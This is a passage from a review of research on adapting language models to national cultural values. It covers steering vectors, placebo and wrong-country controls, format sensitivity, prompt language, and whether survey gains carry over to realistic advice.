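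The dilemmas may not measure the same values as the survey. Dang and colleagues gave both to 65 people in Vietnam. People's survey answers significantly predicted their choices in the dilemmas for six of the ten questions, though the correlation was negative for the question on trust. The other four questions, on happiness, national pride, petitions and post-materialist priorities, showed no significant relationship.

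The researchers made each steering vector by running every dilemma twice, once with the option at one end of an axis and once with the opposite option, and averaging the differences in activations. The vectors contain no information about any country, so the same vector can be used for India or Denmark, with only the strength changing. The researchers tuned the strength on a separate set of dilemmas to bring the model as close as possible to the country's real position on the map.

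Naming the country in the prompt produced a statistically significant improvement in only one of 12 model-country combinations. The researchers therefore also tried a longer prompt describing a person who gives the country's typical answers to the ten survey questions. The table shows distances on the cultural map, where lower is closer.

| Model | Country | Default | Survey profile in prompt | Profile and steering |
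| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3 4B | Denmark | 2.08 | 2.03 | 0.48 |
| Qwen3 4B | India | 3.59 | 2.40 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3 4B | Mexico | 3.81 | 3.48 | 0.59 |
| Qwen3 4B | Vietnam | 2.97 | 2.87 | 0.30 |
| Gemma 3 4B | Denmark | 2.14 | 1.19 | 1.63 |
| Gemma 3 4B | India | 3.66 | 2.55 | 0.75 |
| Gemma 3 4B | Mexico | 3.90 | 3.02 | 1.60 |
| Gemma 3 4B | Vietnam | 3.05 | 1.18 | 1.67 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Denmark | 1.71 | 1.68 | 1.30 |
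| Llama 3.2 3B | India | 2.45 | 2.20 | 1.86 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Mexico | 2.65 | 2.76 | 2.05 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Vietnam | 1.80 | 1.53 | 1.14 |

Steering brought Qwen3 very close to all four countries, while Llama 3.2 moved much less. Gemma 3 matched Denmark and Vietnam less closely with the vector added than with the profile alone. A second version, with vectors made while the profile was in the prompt, gave broadly similar results, although it brought Gemma 3 to within 0.96 of Vietnam.

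These results show that values can be shifted inside a model, but they provide little evidence about what the model knows. The profile supplied the country's survey answers, and the researchers used the country's true position to set the strength, so a model that knew nothing about Vietnamese people's values could still have moved toward Vietnam.

All four profiles describe an unhappy person, even the one for Denmark, where people regularly report some of the highest levels of happiness in the world. Dang and colleagues may also have read the happiness scale backwards. If so, some of the advantage of steering over the profile alone could come from correcting for a bad prompt.

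### Moving one axis moves the other

Ideally, a developer could make a model more secular without changing its position between survival and self-expression. Dang and colleagues measured how far steering falls short of this with an entanglement ratio:

E = movement along the other axis / movement along the intended axis

A ratio of 0 means only the intended axis changed, and 1 means both changed equally. With steering alone, the average ratio was 0.72 for Llama 3.2, 0.77 for Gemma 3 and 0.81 for Qwen3. Moving Qwen3 one unit along the intended axis moved it about 0.8 units along the other, on average. Adding the survey profile reduced the ratio to 0.53 for Llama 3.2, but only to 0.73 and 0.74 for the other two.

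Dang and colleagues point out that the two axes are also correlated in human data, at 0.474 across countries in the World Values Survey. A model could easily have learned this link from human writing. But the link looks stronger in the models. If both axes have the same spread, a correlation of 0.474 means that a country one unit higher on one axis is on average only about half a unit higher on the other. Some of the extra strength may come from the map itself, since a single survey answer can affect a model's position on both axes.

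The coupling is a problem for countries that don't follow the general pattern. Steering toward a country that combines traditional religious values with strong self-expression would require moving the model along the two axes separately. Gemma 3 had a similar problem with Denmark, where steering with the profile moved it toward Danish values on the traditional-secular axis but away from them on the survival-self-expression axis. Dao-Sy and colleagues, who tested steering as a baseline for DISCA, suspect that one fixed direction cannot match six moral preferences at once.

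Stronger steering doesn't solve this. In Dang and colleagues' tests, the models stopped moving across the map at a strength of about 0.5 to 0.6, while their text became less fluent. Steering also lowered accuracy on a general knowledge test. Gemma 3's accuracy fell from 60.8 percent to 56.2 percent with the profile alone, and to 53.6 percent with the profile and steering. Qwen3 lost 3.4 points and Llama 3.2 lost 1.0.

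### Access to the model's internals

Steering requires reading and changing a model's activations. Anyone can do this with an open model running on their own computers, but only the company that runs a commercial model could do it if the public can reach that model only through an online service. Veselovsky, Khanuja and Dang and their colleagues all steered open models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, so their results may not carry over to the much larger models that most people use.

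A developer also has to choose a layer and a strength, and good choices differ between models and countries. All three groups made these choices by measuring success, using correct local answers, ratings from language models or a country's position in the survey. A vector can be made from a country's name alone, but choosing the right strength requires other evidence about the country.

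## Do the gains come from knowledge about the culture?

If a model's answers move closer to Nigerians' answers after the prompt names Nigeria, the model may have used what it knows about Nigeria, but the improvement could also have other causes. Only some studies include controls that would rule these out. In those studies, a country's name usually carries some real information about the country, but in several of them the wrong country's name or profile produced much of the same gain.

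### Other explanations for a better score

| Explanation | Why the score improves | Control that would expose it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any added text changes the answers | Some of the changes happen to be improvements | A placebo prompt with an irrelevant detail |
| Any country's name moves the model away from its default | The default is far from most countries, so a general move away from it often helps | Another country's name or profile |
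| The answers become less extreme | National averages tend to lie between the extremes, so moderate answers avoid large errors | Default answers made less extreme without mentioning a country |
| The result depends on the question's format | The model handles one order or labeling of the options better than another | The same questions in several formats |

The wrong-country control is especially useful because it splits the gain into two parts:

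total gain = (default error − error with the wrong country) + (error with the wrong country − error with the right country)

The first bracket is the general gain, which doesn't require knowing anything about the target culture. The second is the specific gain. If a model's error is 40 by default, 25 with the wrong country and 20 with the right one, the total gain is 20 points, but only 5 of them depend on the country being right.

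### Placebo prompts

Patients often get better after taking a pill with no active ingredient, so a new drug has to do better than such a placebo. Mukherjee, Adilazuarda and colleagues (2024), in *Cultural Conditioning or Placebo?*, applied this idea to four language models. They added one detail about a person to each question. The details that pointed to a culture were a country, a personal name, a food and a word for a relative. The placebos were a disease, a hobby, a favorite programming language, a favorite planet and a house number. They used 30 examples of each kind of detail and five wordings of each prompt.

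The questions came from four datasets. Answers should depend on culture in EtiCor, which covers etiquette, and in CALI, whose questions are about whether one statement follows from another for American and Indian readers. Answers should not depend on culture in MMLU's science questions or in ETHICS, a set of everyday moral judgments.

For each question, the researchers counted how many of the five wordings led to each option, then calculated the variance of these counts across the 30 examples. For instance, if a model answers "acceptable" to all five wordings with 15 of the house numbers and to none with the other 15, the variance is 6.25. If the house number makes no difference, the variance is 0.

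If a model's answers reflected the cultural meaning of the details, they would vary most when a cultural detail accompanied a cultural question. Only GPT-4 came close to this pattern. The answers of Llama 3, Mistral and GPT-3.5 varied about as much with placebos as with cultural details, and they also varied on the supposedly neutral questions. Naming a country or a food changed up to 15 of Llama 3's 50 answers on MMLU. Naming India changed 7, while naming biryani, the food used to represent India, changed 14. Llama 3 judged picking a neighbor's prized roses acceptable when answering as a learner of the programming language Groovy, but unacceptable when answering as a learner of Java.

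In the published version, Mukherjee and colleagues limit their doubts to models whose responses vary too much when a prompt contains arbitrary details. They also found that some of the questions meant to be neutral were not. GPT-4's responses varied most on ETHICS dilemmas that cultures could reasonably resolve differently.

The study measured how much the answers changed, not whether they improved. A country's name and a house number could change the same number of answers even if only the name brought them closer to people's answers. The datasets also made it hard to check for improvement, because CALI has correct answers for only two countries and EtiCor has them only by continent.

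Schäfer, Combs and colleagues (2024), in *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?*, looked at whether the changes followed a pattern. GPT-4o and Claude rated how offensive or polite texts were on a five-point scale. The prompt described either a person's gender, race, age, occupation and education, or placebo details such as height, zodiac sign and house number. The placebos changed the ratings substantially, in some cases more than the demographic details did. But the ratings differed little from one zodiac sign or house number to another, while they did vary with some of the demographic details. For example, Claude's politeness ratings moved 0.16 points from its default for people aged 18 to 24, and 0.26 points for people over 65.

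So demographic details had a more systematic effect than placebos. But the effects were small, and Schäfer and colleagues ran each experiment only once. They also compared the ratings the model gave with demographic details to its default ratings, so the systematic changes may not have made the ratings more accurate.

A newer study, *Signal or Spurious Cue?* (2026), measured separately how much naming a country moved models' predictions and whether it made them more accurate. Five models predicted the answers of anonymous survey respondents from six countries. Naming the respondent's real country made the predictions more accurate. But naming a randomly chosen country also moved the predictions toward that country's answers, even when the prompt explained that the country was random and had nothing to do with the respondent.

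A good placebo should resemble the cultural prompt as closely as possible. *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* (2026) does this by filling the gaps in a conversation template with either culture-specific details or neutral expressions. The two versions are almost the same length, so comparing them is fairer than comparing a long cultural prompt with a bare question.

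### What happens with the wrong country?

*The American Ghost in the Machine* reports each model's distance from all six countries after the prompt named one of them. The table uses these figures to run a wrong-country test on GPT-5, with averages calculated from the published distances. A lower number means the model was closer to the country.

| Country | No country named | Right country named | Average with the other five names | Closest result with another name |
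| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 87 | 83 | 230 | 75 (France) |
| Japan | 255 | 253 | 255 | 226 (Iran) |
| Iran | 202 | 203 | 182 | 143 (France) |
| India | 187 | 128 | 164 | 113 (Iran) |
| France | 205 | 159 | 216 | 187 (Japan) |
| China | 237 | 181 | 186 | 84 (Iran) |

Naming China brought GPT-5 about 56 points closer to China, but the other five names brought it about 52 points closer on average, so almost none of the gain was specific to China. Telling the model to answer as an Iranian brought it far closer to China than naming China did. The gain for France was entirely specific, because the other names moved the model slightly away from France. For India, about 36 of the 60 points depended on naming India.

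Comparing the right name with the best of the five wrong ones is a harsh test, since one of the five may do well by luck. Their average is a fairer comparison, and the right name did clearly better than that average for the United States, India and France. Results also depend on the model. Naming Japan brought DeepSeek V3.1 to within 98 points of Japan, while the other names left it 201 points away on average.

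Dao-Sy and colleagues ran a wrong-country test on DISCA, their method of combining four personas based on survey data. They replaced each country's survey profile with another country's, chosen either at random or for being the most different. The table gives the average error on moral dilemmas over 20 countries.

| Profile | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (default answers) | 0.449 | 0.468 |
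| Most distant country | 0.359 | 0.416 |
| Random other country | 0.357 | 0.412 |
| Right country | 0.356 | 0.395 |

On the 7-billion-parameter model, a wrong profile raised the error by only 0.001 to 0.003 and kept 97 to 99 percent of the improvement. On the 14-billion-parameter model, it raised the error by about 0.02 and kept 71 to 76 percent. Only the most distant profile on the larger model had a statistically significant effect. The right profile did better than the wrong one in just 10 to 12 of the 20 countries.

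The result for the larger model depends on which default answers it is compared with. Dao-Sy and colleagues calculated one set together with the personas' answers, and that set had an error of 0.403. Compared with that set, the wrong profiles made the match slightly worse and the right profile made it slightly better, so the small remaining gain was specific to the country. The dilemmas were always in the target country's language, so even a wrong profile left some hint about the country.

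Dao-Sy and colleagues also compared the answers DISCA produced for one country with those of people in a different, randomly chosen country, and repeated this matching 1,000 times. Most of the random matchings had an error at least as low as the correct matching's, both for DISCA's answers and for the default answers. If the answers fit particular countries, the correct matching should have had a lower error than nearly all the random ones.

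A test on the European Social Survey gave more support to the idea that models use knowledge about particular countries. In *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, two small models answered 42 questions as respondents from 30 countries. When the prompt gave only a person's gender, age and year of birth, the models' average answers for each country had almost no relation to the real ones (median correlation −0.03). Adding the country's name raised the correlation to 0.52.

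The two tests also used different measures. DISCA's error measures the distance between answers, which a general shift can reduce in every country. A correlation across countries measures whether the model ranks them correctly, and moving every country's answers by the same amount doesn't change the ranking. A better correlation is therefore stronger evidence that the model knows how countries differ.

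The models' knowledge was still fairly rough. Averaging the survey results of neighboring countries predicted a country's average answers more accurately than the models did and ranked the countries about as well. Giving the models more details about each respondent did not consistently improve the predictions. A model that predicts religious answers simply because the prompt mentions Poland would produce this pattern.

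An even more direct test changes only the country in a person's description and compares the resulting change in the model's answers with the real difference between the two countries. *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions* (2026) found a correlation of 0.655 between the model's change and the real difference. Excluding very small effects, the model's answers moved in the right direction 72 percent of the time. The study trained its models on survey responses, so the result doesn't show what knowledge the models had before that training. But the same test would work for any method said to use a model's existing knowledge.

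### Why less extreme answers can score better

DISCA's main test averages the probabilities the model gives each option over many dilemmas, then compares these averages with the share of people who chose each option. People rarely all agree, so these shares usually aren't near 0 or 1. A very confident model therefore makes large errors, and it can reduce them just by becoming less confident.

The model's probability for an option depends on the gap between the scores of the two options:

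P = 1 / (1 + e^(−gap/T))

Here T is a temperature, and a higher one brings the probability closer to one half. This can reduce the error even if the model has learned nothing about a country. Suppose 70 percent of a country's people would save the younger person, and the model's gap in favor of doing so is 4. With T = 1, the probability is 0.98, which is 0.28 too high. With T = 8, it is 0.62, which is 0.08 too low. The error also shrinks when the model's gap favors the wrong side. A gap of −4 gives a probability of 0.02 with T = 1 and 0.38 with T = 8, so the error falls from 0.68 to 0.32.

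Dao-Sy and colleagues tried this on the default answers of their seven main models. With T = 8, four of the models matched people better than they did with full DISCA. For example, Phi-3.5-mini's error fell from 0.638 to 0.520, compared with 0.571 with DISCA. DISCA remained better on the other three, including Phi-4, whose error was 0.346 with DISCA and 0.381 with the higher temperature. The researchers picked the temperature by looking at the human answers, so a developer couldn't use this method for a country without such data. Still, the result shows that part of DISCA's gain requires no cultural information.

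Moderate answers also have low error when a country's own values are close to average. India had the lowest error in Sukiennik and colleagues' test for this reason, since the models' answers for all 20 countries were near the middle of Hofstede's dimensions. To correct for this, they used the deviation ratio, which divides the distance between a country's values and the world average by the distance between the models' answers and the country's values.

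A model that gave the world average for every country would have a ratio of exactly 1, because its distance from each country would equal that country's distance from the average. Fifteen of the 20 countries had ratios below 1, with Bangladesh the lowest at 0.59. For these countries, someone who knew only the world average would have done better than the models did on average. Some of this may come from the questionnaire, because its scores are meant for comparing matched groups of people and may be shifted when a model answers.

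Bunching also doesn't prove that a model knows nothing. It might rank countries correctly while making the differences between them too small.

Conversely, models may show larger differences between countries without being more accurate. Eriksson and colleagues found that models underestimated how much everyday norms vary between societies. Asking in the local languages removed 22 to 69 percent of this shortfall, depending on the model. To test whether the extra variation was real, they asked the models about four societies in each of four languages, so that each society was also paired with languages other than its own. The extra variation matched the surveyed differences better in only two of the four models.

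### How much does the format matter?

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, questioned three assumptions behind research on cultural alignment:

- A model's answers stay stable when only the format of a question changes.
- Matching a culture on a few issues predicts matching it on others.
- Prompts can reliably make a model answer as people from a culture would.

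They tested stability on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three other models, using 180 questions from GlobalOpinionQA. They reversed the order of the four options or switched the required reply between a number and the option's text. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often shifted the answers by more than 0.114, which is one standard deviation of the differences between the 15 countries in the study.

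This is a serious problem for a study that reports small gains from a single format. But 0.114 is only about a third of the distance between neighboring options on a four-point scale. National averages tend to lie close together because they combine many people's answers, while a model that picks one option can only move in whole steps. Its answers can therefore shift by more than the difference between two countries without being extremely unstable.

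When the models rated pairs of job application letters that expressed opposite cultural values, asking them to explain their reasoning first also significantly changed the ratings on three of Hofstede's six dimensions. Changing the number of points on the rating scale did so on five.

Khan and colleagues also reexamined other researchers' finding that GPT-4o values human lives differently depending on nationality. GPT-4o again favored some countries over others when a four-point scale forced a preference, but it chose "no preference" in every comparison when a five-point scale included that neutral option. The forced choice may create a preference that the model would not otherwise express, or the neutral option may hide one that it has.

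A prompt's format can also hide what a model knows. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions* found that models ranked countries backwards on some questions when the prompt gave a scale only as numbers, such as 0 to 10. Labeling the ends of the scale in words fixed the problem. The models apparently associated the right attitudes with the countries but read the scale in the wrong direction. A study that used only numeric scales might have wrongly concluded that the models lacked the knowledge.

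Pandey, Saha and Choudhury argue in *To Generate or Discriminate?* that when a model produces a poor answer for a given group, this may reflect the difficulty of the task more than cultural bias. They suggest reversing the task by giving the model an answer and asking which group it came from. Doing well on this would be evidence of knowledge, but it wouldn't show that the model uses that knowledge when it answers questions.

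### Does matching some values predict matching others?

To test the second assumption, Khan and colleagues had the models answer Hofstede's questionnaire as people from 65 countries. They grouped the countries by the resulting scores on all six dimensions, then checked whether fewer dimensions would produce the same groups. With only one or two dimensions, the agreement was close to chance.

The human data showed the same pattern, so the cause is mainly the dimensions themselves and not a special weakness of language models. It still limits what a good score can show. If a country's actual score for individualism does little to predict its other scores, a model that matches the country on individualism may not match it on anything else. Agreement rose above 0.8, where 1 is perfect, when the researchers used most of the dimensions, but they were then comparing nearly the same data.

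### Are prompted models closer to people than before?

To test the third assumption, Khan and colleagues told the models to answer as people from each of 15 countries. They used a prompt based on AlKhamissi and colleagues' anthropological prompt, and another that a program had optimized using people's answers to half of the questions. They then calculated

ratio = average distance between models and national populations / average distance between national populations

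The ratio was 6.14 with the anthropological prompt and 1.94 with the optimized one, so people in one country were a better guide to people in another than the models were, even though the prompts told the models which country to represent.

These figures measure how far the prompted models still are from people, but the test doesn't include the models' default answers, so it can't show whether the prompts helped. A ratio of 6.14 would be an improvement if the default ratio were 8, but a worse result if it were 4.

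The ratio may also exaggerate the remaining distance. If the national figures are averages, two countries might score 0.50 and 0.55 on a question, a difference of 0.05. A model that picks one of four options can only score 0, 0.33, 0.67 or 1, so it will be at least 0.12 away from both countries, even if it gives the most common answer in each. Comparing the model's probabilities with the full distribution of people's answers would avoid this problem.

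Khan and colleagues caution that they tested a limited set of cases and that all three assumptions may hold under particular conditions. They do not claim that evaluations of cultural alignment are fundamentally invalid.

### The controls a study needs

To show that a method works by using what a model already knows about a culture, a study needs at least these controls:

1. **Matching default answers.** The researchers should collect default answers to all the questions in the same format, and repeat them to measure random variation. Retesting only the questions a model got wrong, as Choenni and Shutova did, can make chance look like improvement.
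2. **A placebo prompt.** It should have the same length and structure as the cultural prompt.
3. **The wrong country.** The researchers should test the names or profiles of several other countries and report the specific gain separately from the general one.
4. **Baselines without knowledge of the country.** One is the default answers at a higher temperature, chosen without using the target country's data. Another is the same average answer for every country.
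5. **Several formats.** These should include both orders of the options, and the prompt should explain the scale in words.
6. **A version without survey data.** If a method puts a country's survey answers in the prompt or uses them to adjust its settings, the gain may come from the survey. An optimized prompt also needs testing on questions that the program did not use to optimize it.

If a study can run only one of these tests, the wrong-country test is the most valuable. Prompts that name Kenya and Norway have the same length and format, and both can make a model's answers less extreme. If only the Kenya prompt brings the answers closer to Kenyans' survey answers, the model must associate something with Kenya in particular. That association could still be a stereotype, but it would have to be one that fits the survey.

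## Do the gains hold across countries, languages and tasks?

The methods tend to help most for countries whose answers are far from a model's default answers, but there are exceptions. The results for African countries are uneven. Naming a country in an English prompt works about as well as naming it in the local language. Better survey answers don't reliably carry over to advice and decisions.

### Which countries gain and which lose?

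The table shows where each method helped and where it made little difference or did harm. The comparison column matters because some studies compare their method with a prompt that names no country, and others with a prompt that already names one.

| Method and model | Compared with | Who gained | Who lost or gained little |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Country named, GPT-4o | No country named | Jordan | Finland, Luxembourg, Andorra, Switzerland, Taiwan |
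| Forecasting prompt, GPT-5.4 | No country named | Egypt, Jordan, Morocco | United States, Canada, Britain |
| Optimized prompt, GPT-OSS-120B | No country named | Jordan | United States |
| Persona panel (DISCA), Phi-4 | Default answers | United States | Iran |
| Five survey answers, Llama 3 | Country named | Bolivia, Thailand, India, China | United States, Australia, New Zealand, Nigeria |
| Training on the model's own answers, Llama 3 | Country named | Kenya, Bolivia, Nigeria, Netherlands, United States | Ethiopia, Germany, China, New Zealand |
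| Steering vector, Gemma 3 | Survey profile in the prompt | India, Mexico | Denmark, Vietnam |

The first three rows fit the expected pattern, except for Taiwan. The persona panel does not seem to fit, since the United States gained and Iran lost. Phi-4's default answers to the panel's crash dilemmas were farther from Americans' choices (an error of 0.50) than from Iranians' (0.40). Distance from the default may therefore matter more than whether a country is Western, although the evidence comes from only two countries.

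The pattern is weaker when the prompt already names the country. Xu and colleagues give scores for 18 countries, so each country's starting score can be correlated with its gain. A negative correlation means that countries with lower starting scores gained more. The correlation is −0.44 for adding five survey answers, −0.50 for training with the cross-culture prompt and −0.08 for basic training. Only the second is statistically significant, because with 18 countries a correlation has to reach about 0.47 in either direction. These figures also exaggerate the pattern somewhat, because a country whose starting score is low by chance will tend to score higher on the next test whatever the method.

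Combining the two methods produces a much clearer split between countries. When the trained model also saw five survey answers, the seven rich Western countries scored 1.9 points lower on average than they had with the untrained model and only the country's name in the prompt, while the other eleven scored 4.9 points higher. The overall gain was 2.2 points, but scores fell for six of the seven Western countries, so a developer would do better to use the combination only for some countries.

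The combination also had a surprisingly large effect in Africa:

| Country | Country named | With five survey answers | After basic training | With both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kenya | 60.09 | 62.23 | 62.73 | 66.65 |
| Nigeria | 60.46 | 58.59 | 62.81 | 63.16 |
| Ethiopia | 61.92 | 62.76 | 60.47 | 63.24 |
| Zimbabwe | 63.65 | 64.84 | 64.01 | 69.12 |

On average, the survey answers alone added 0.6 points for these countries and training alone added 1.0, but the two together added 4.0. Training may have made the model more likely to depart from its default, and so better able to use the answers in its prompt. This doesn't explain why Ethiopia gained so much less than Kenya.

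The data are too limited to settle such questions. Xu and colleagues give these scores without margins of error, so a difference of a point or two could be due to chance. Ethiopia's score fell 1.5 points with basic training here, but it rose 3.2 when Luo and colleagues retested the method with a newer Llama model and a different survey. The evidence for steering is even more limited, because the test on values covered only the four countries in the table.

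### Does the prompt's language matter?

People in most countries will write to a chatbot in their own language, but most of these studies used English. Rigouts Terryn and Bulté (2026), in *LLMs and Cultural Values*, separated the effect of the prompt's language from that of naming a culture. They gave ten models 63 survey items, 24 from Hofstede's questionnaire and 39 from the World Values Survey. They paired 11 languages with 11 countries, such as Turkish with Turkey and Hindi with India, and had first-language speakers correct the translations. They repeated each prompt 12 times and collected 332,640 answers.

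The main comparison used three kinds of prompt:

- **Language only:** the question in the local language, with an instruction to reply as a human
- **Both:** the question in the local language, with an instruction to reply as, for example, a Turkish person
- **Culture named in English:** the same instruction and question in English

The researchers also tried prompts without any such instruction, but left them out of the main comparison because the models kept switching between answering as a person and as a machine. GPT-4 sometimes rated leisure as very important, and at other times rated it as not at all important because an AI doesn't need leisure. The same switching may affect some of the default answers in other studies. GPT-4 also gave a usable answer to 91 percent of these questions in English but only 36 percent in Persian, so a comparison between languages can use a different set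 of questions for each.

There are two measures of how well the models' answers match people's. The first takes one question at a time and correlates the models' answers for the 11 countries with the real national averages. A high correlation means, for example, that the models rate religion as more important when answering for countries where people rate it as more important. The second takes one country at a time and correlates the models' answers with people's across 23 questions. A high correlation means that a model answering as a Turk gives high and low ratings to the same things as Turks do.

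| Correlation with people's answers | Language only | Both | Culture named in English |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Across countries, World Values Survey questions | 0.23 | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| Across countries, Hofstede's dimensions | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.53 |
| Across questions, within the target country | 0.47 | 0.57 | 0.55 |

Naming the culture helped much more than using its language. Doing both was worse than naming the culture in English on the first two measures and only slightly better on the third.

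Changing the language changed the answers a great deal. *LLMs and Cultural Values* measures this with the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the 11 countries' answers divided by their mean. On the World Values Survey questions, the coefficient was 0.16 with language alone and 0.18 with the culture named in English, compared with 0.21 among people. On Hofstede's questions, language moved the answers more than the culture's name did (0.21 versus 0.15). The answers therefore varied about as much between languages as people's answers vary between countries, but these differences mostly had little to do with how people in those countries differ.

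Poor translation is unlikely to explain this, at least for the World Values Survey. The prompts used the survey's official translations, which don't always mean the same thing as the English. In German, for example, "having casual sex" becomes sex with frequently changing partners in fleeting relationships. Germans answered the German wording, so a model that reads it should have an advantage over one that reads the English, but the English prompts still did better.

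A more likely explanation is that the models handle most other languages less well than English. Zhang and colleagues corrected for that weakness and found that local languages usually give better access to local facts. Rigouts Terryn and Bulté's comparison doesn't correct for it. Their ten models also date from 2024 or earlier, but the result does not seem to be limited to old models. When Wedgwood and colleagues changed only the language, newer models' answers came little or no closer to survey answers. Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale's *Multilingual != Multicultural* likewise argues that a model can be skilled in a language without representing its speakers' culture appropriately.

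### The countries that models stay close to

Whatever the prompt, the models' answers in the ten-model study stayed closest to those of people in Germany, the Netherlands, the United States and Japan. Averaged over English prompts that named a culture, the correlation was 0.73 with Americans' answers and 0.71 with Germans', but 0.27 with Chinese people's and 0.11 with Indians'. The models from Chinese companies showed the same pattern. Japan's place in this group is less surprising given that Japanese people's answers to these questions are fairly close to those of the other three populations.

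The models' answers often stayed close to those of the four favored countries even when the prompt named another country. When the models answered in English as an Indian person, their answers had a correlation of 0.20 with Indians' answers and 0.72 with Americans'. Answering as an Egyptian moved the models farthest from the favored countries, but their answers still correlated more strongly with those of Iranians (0.67) and Turks (0.62) than with those of Egyptians (0.48), as if the prompt had brought out a general idea of the region.

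Because the researchers compared every prompt with every country, their results also show the effect of naming the wrong country. On average, naming the right country in English raised the correlation by 0.16 compared with naming one of the other ten. The gain was 0.31 for Egypt, 0.29 for the Netherlands, 0.10 for India and 0.02 for Brazil. On this measure, the four favored countries, which are closest to the default, gained 0.19 on average, and the other seven gained 0.15.

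This seems to conflict with GPT-4o's losses for Finland and its neighbors on the cultural map. The results differ partly because the comparison here is with other countries' names, while the map study compared naming a country with naming none. A correlation also ignores exaggeration. Suppose people in a country rate three behaviors 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, and a model rates them 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. The correlation is a perfect 1, although two of the three ratings are off by 0.3. A model that knows how the Dutch differ from other people but overstates the difference would score well on correlation and badly on distance. Some of the models' answers read like caricature. When asked about an ideal job as a Dutch person, Gemini described leading bicycle tours past windmills, tulips and cheese factories, and Llama began several Russian answers with "Comrade".

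The match also depended on the question. The models did well on the importance of religion and on sex before marriage, with correlations up to about 0.9 for some models. They tended to rank countries backwards on the importance of politics and of knowing about science. On homosexuality, national averages differ widely, with a coefficient of variation of 0.59, but the models called it justifiable in most settings and reached only 0.29 even with the culture named in English. A good average score for a country can therefore hide a poor match on the questions where countries differ most.

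### Do survey answers carry over to advice and decisions?

Survey questions usually cover one value at a time. Someone can answer that family duty and personal freedom are both very important, and the survey will not show which comes first when a daughter wants to take a job abroad. Advice to the daughter has to put one first. The advice also reflects the model's training to be helpful and tactful, which hardly matters when the model only has to return a number. A prompt can therefore change a model's survey answers without changing its advice much. Tao and colleagues note that people's answers to values surveys are related to how they behave, but caution against assuming the same of language models.

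Some earlier results suggest that how well a model matches a culture depends on the test. In *The Culture Within*, models picked a country's custom from two options more often than they followed it when giving open-ended advice, and DISCA's gains on crash dilemmas mostly didn't carry over to other tests. But neither study compared a model's values on a questionnaire with its values in realistic situations, using the same people as the reference for both.

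Re3Culture, the dataset behind *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, makes that comparison possible. It covers 924 people: 210 in China, 186 in Japan, 186 in South Korea and 342 in Singapore. Each filled in two questionnaires, one on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten basic values and one on Hofstede's dimensions. Participants then considered situations, many of them from real conversations with chatbots, such as whether neighbors should press people to set their air conditioning to 25°C in a heatwave. They kept only the situations they rated at least 4 out of 5 for cultural importance, distinctiveness and realism. For each one, they picked the values that should decide it, ranked them and wrote an answer. This produced 6,402 records.

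Even for people, the questionnaire poorly predicted which values they would prioritize in specific situations. When a person ranked one value above another in a situation, their questionnaire answers gave the same order about 53 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Priorities also changed with the topic. Conformity counted for more than self-direction on questions about law, rights and social justice (0.201 versus 0.153), but for much less on personal life choices (0.115 versus 0.361).

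The 53 percent figure may be too low. Participants chose only about three values per situation, and GPT-5.4 then sorted these into Schwartz's ten categories, so some of the mismatch could come from sorting errors. The values people chose for a particular situation matched their written answers much more closely. A language model judged 95.3 percent of the answers consistent with those values. This fell to 84.5 percent when the researchers swapped the top two values, which suggests that their order mattered too.

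The researchers then gave the same questionnaires and situations to language models, including GPT-5.6-sol, Grok-4.6, DeepSeek-v4-pro and Kimi-k2.6, as well as models from Japan, South Korea and Singapore. They used three prompts:

- **Direct:** answer with the model's default judgment
- **Cultural:** answer according to values widely shared in the target culture today
- **Demographic:** answer as one person from that culture with a given age, gender and other details

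In each situation, the model picked and ranked one to three values from a list and then wrote an answer of up to 200 words. The first value counted double. If a model ranked three values, they received weights of 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25. Averaging these weights over many situations gives a distribution, which the researchers compared with the human one using optimal transport:

D = min Σⱼₖ πⱼₖ Cⱼₖ

Here πⱼₖ is the weight moved from value j to value k, and Cⱼₖ is the cost of moving it, which is low for values with similar meanings. D is the smallest total cost of turning the model's distribution into the human one. D is therefore small when the model favors "being honest and transparent" and people favor "communicating openly and honestly."

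The cultural and demographic prompts brought the leading models closer to people on the questionnaires. Neither prompt did so consistently in the realistic situations, either across all topics combined or within individual topics. This is the most direct evidence so far that cultural prompting can improve a model's survey answers without improving the values it applies to a realistic problem.

Two features of the test make the size of the gap uncertain. On the questionnaires, the direct prompt was in English and the other two were in the local language, except for Singapore, so the change of language could have contributed to the gain. In the situations, the lists of values already leaned toward the target culture because the researchers had reserved up to three places on each list for values that models named when playing someone from that culture. Models given the direct prompt received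 these hints too, which left less for the cultural prompt to add. The results also cover only four Asian countries.

People may not prefer advice that fits their culture's values. The same researchers analyzed users' comments on why they preferred some chatbot answers over others. Although all 775 conversations were about values or controversial topics, only 11.4 percent of the comments mentioned agreement with the user's values, while 55.7 percent mentioned helpfulness. A developer who tests a culturally adapted assistant by asking people which answers they like better could therefore mistake a more helpful answer for a better cultural match.

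### Countries without survey records

Methods that put survey answers in a prompt or build personas from them can only work where a survey exists. The seventh wave of the World Values Survey covers 66 countries and territories, though Xu and colleagues describe it as covering only 57. Tao and colleagues reached 112 by pooling three waves and adding the European Values Study, which meant using some answers from as long ago as 2005. They then had to drop five places where at least one of the ten questions used for their map had no valid answers. Coverage is much better by population, since countries that have taken part in the World Values Survey at some point hold over 90 percent of the world's people.

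The survey's gaps are largest where the methods' results are already uneven. Its seventh wave includes only four countries south of the Sahara (Kenya, Nigeria, Ethiopia and Zimbabwe), and Xu and colleagues' African results cover all four. Re3Culture doesn't fill this gap, because it adds detail about four countries that were already in the survey.

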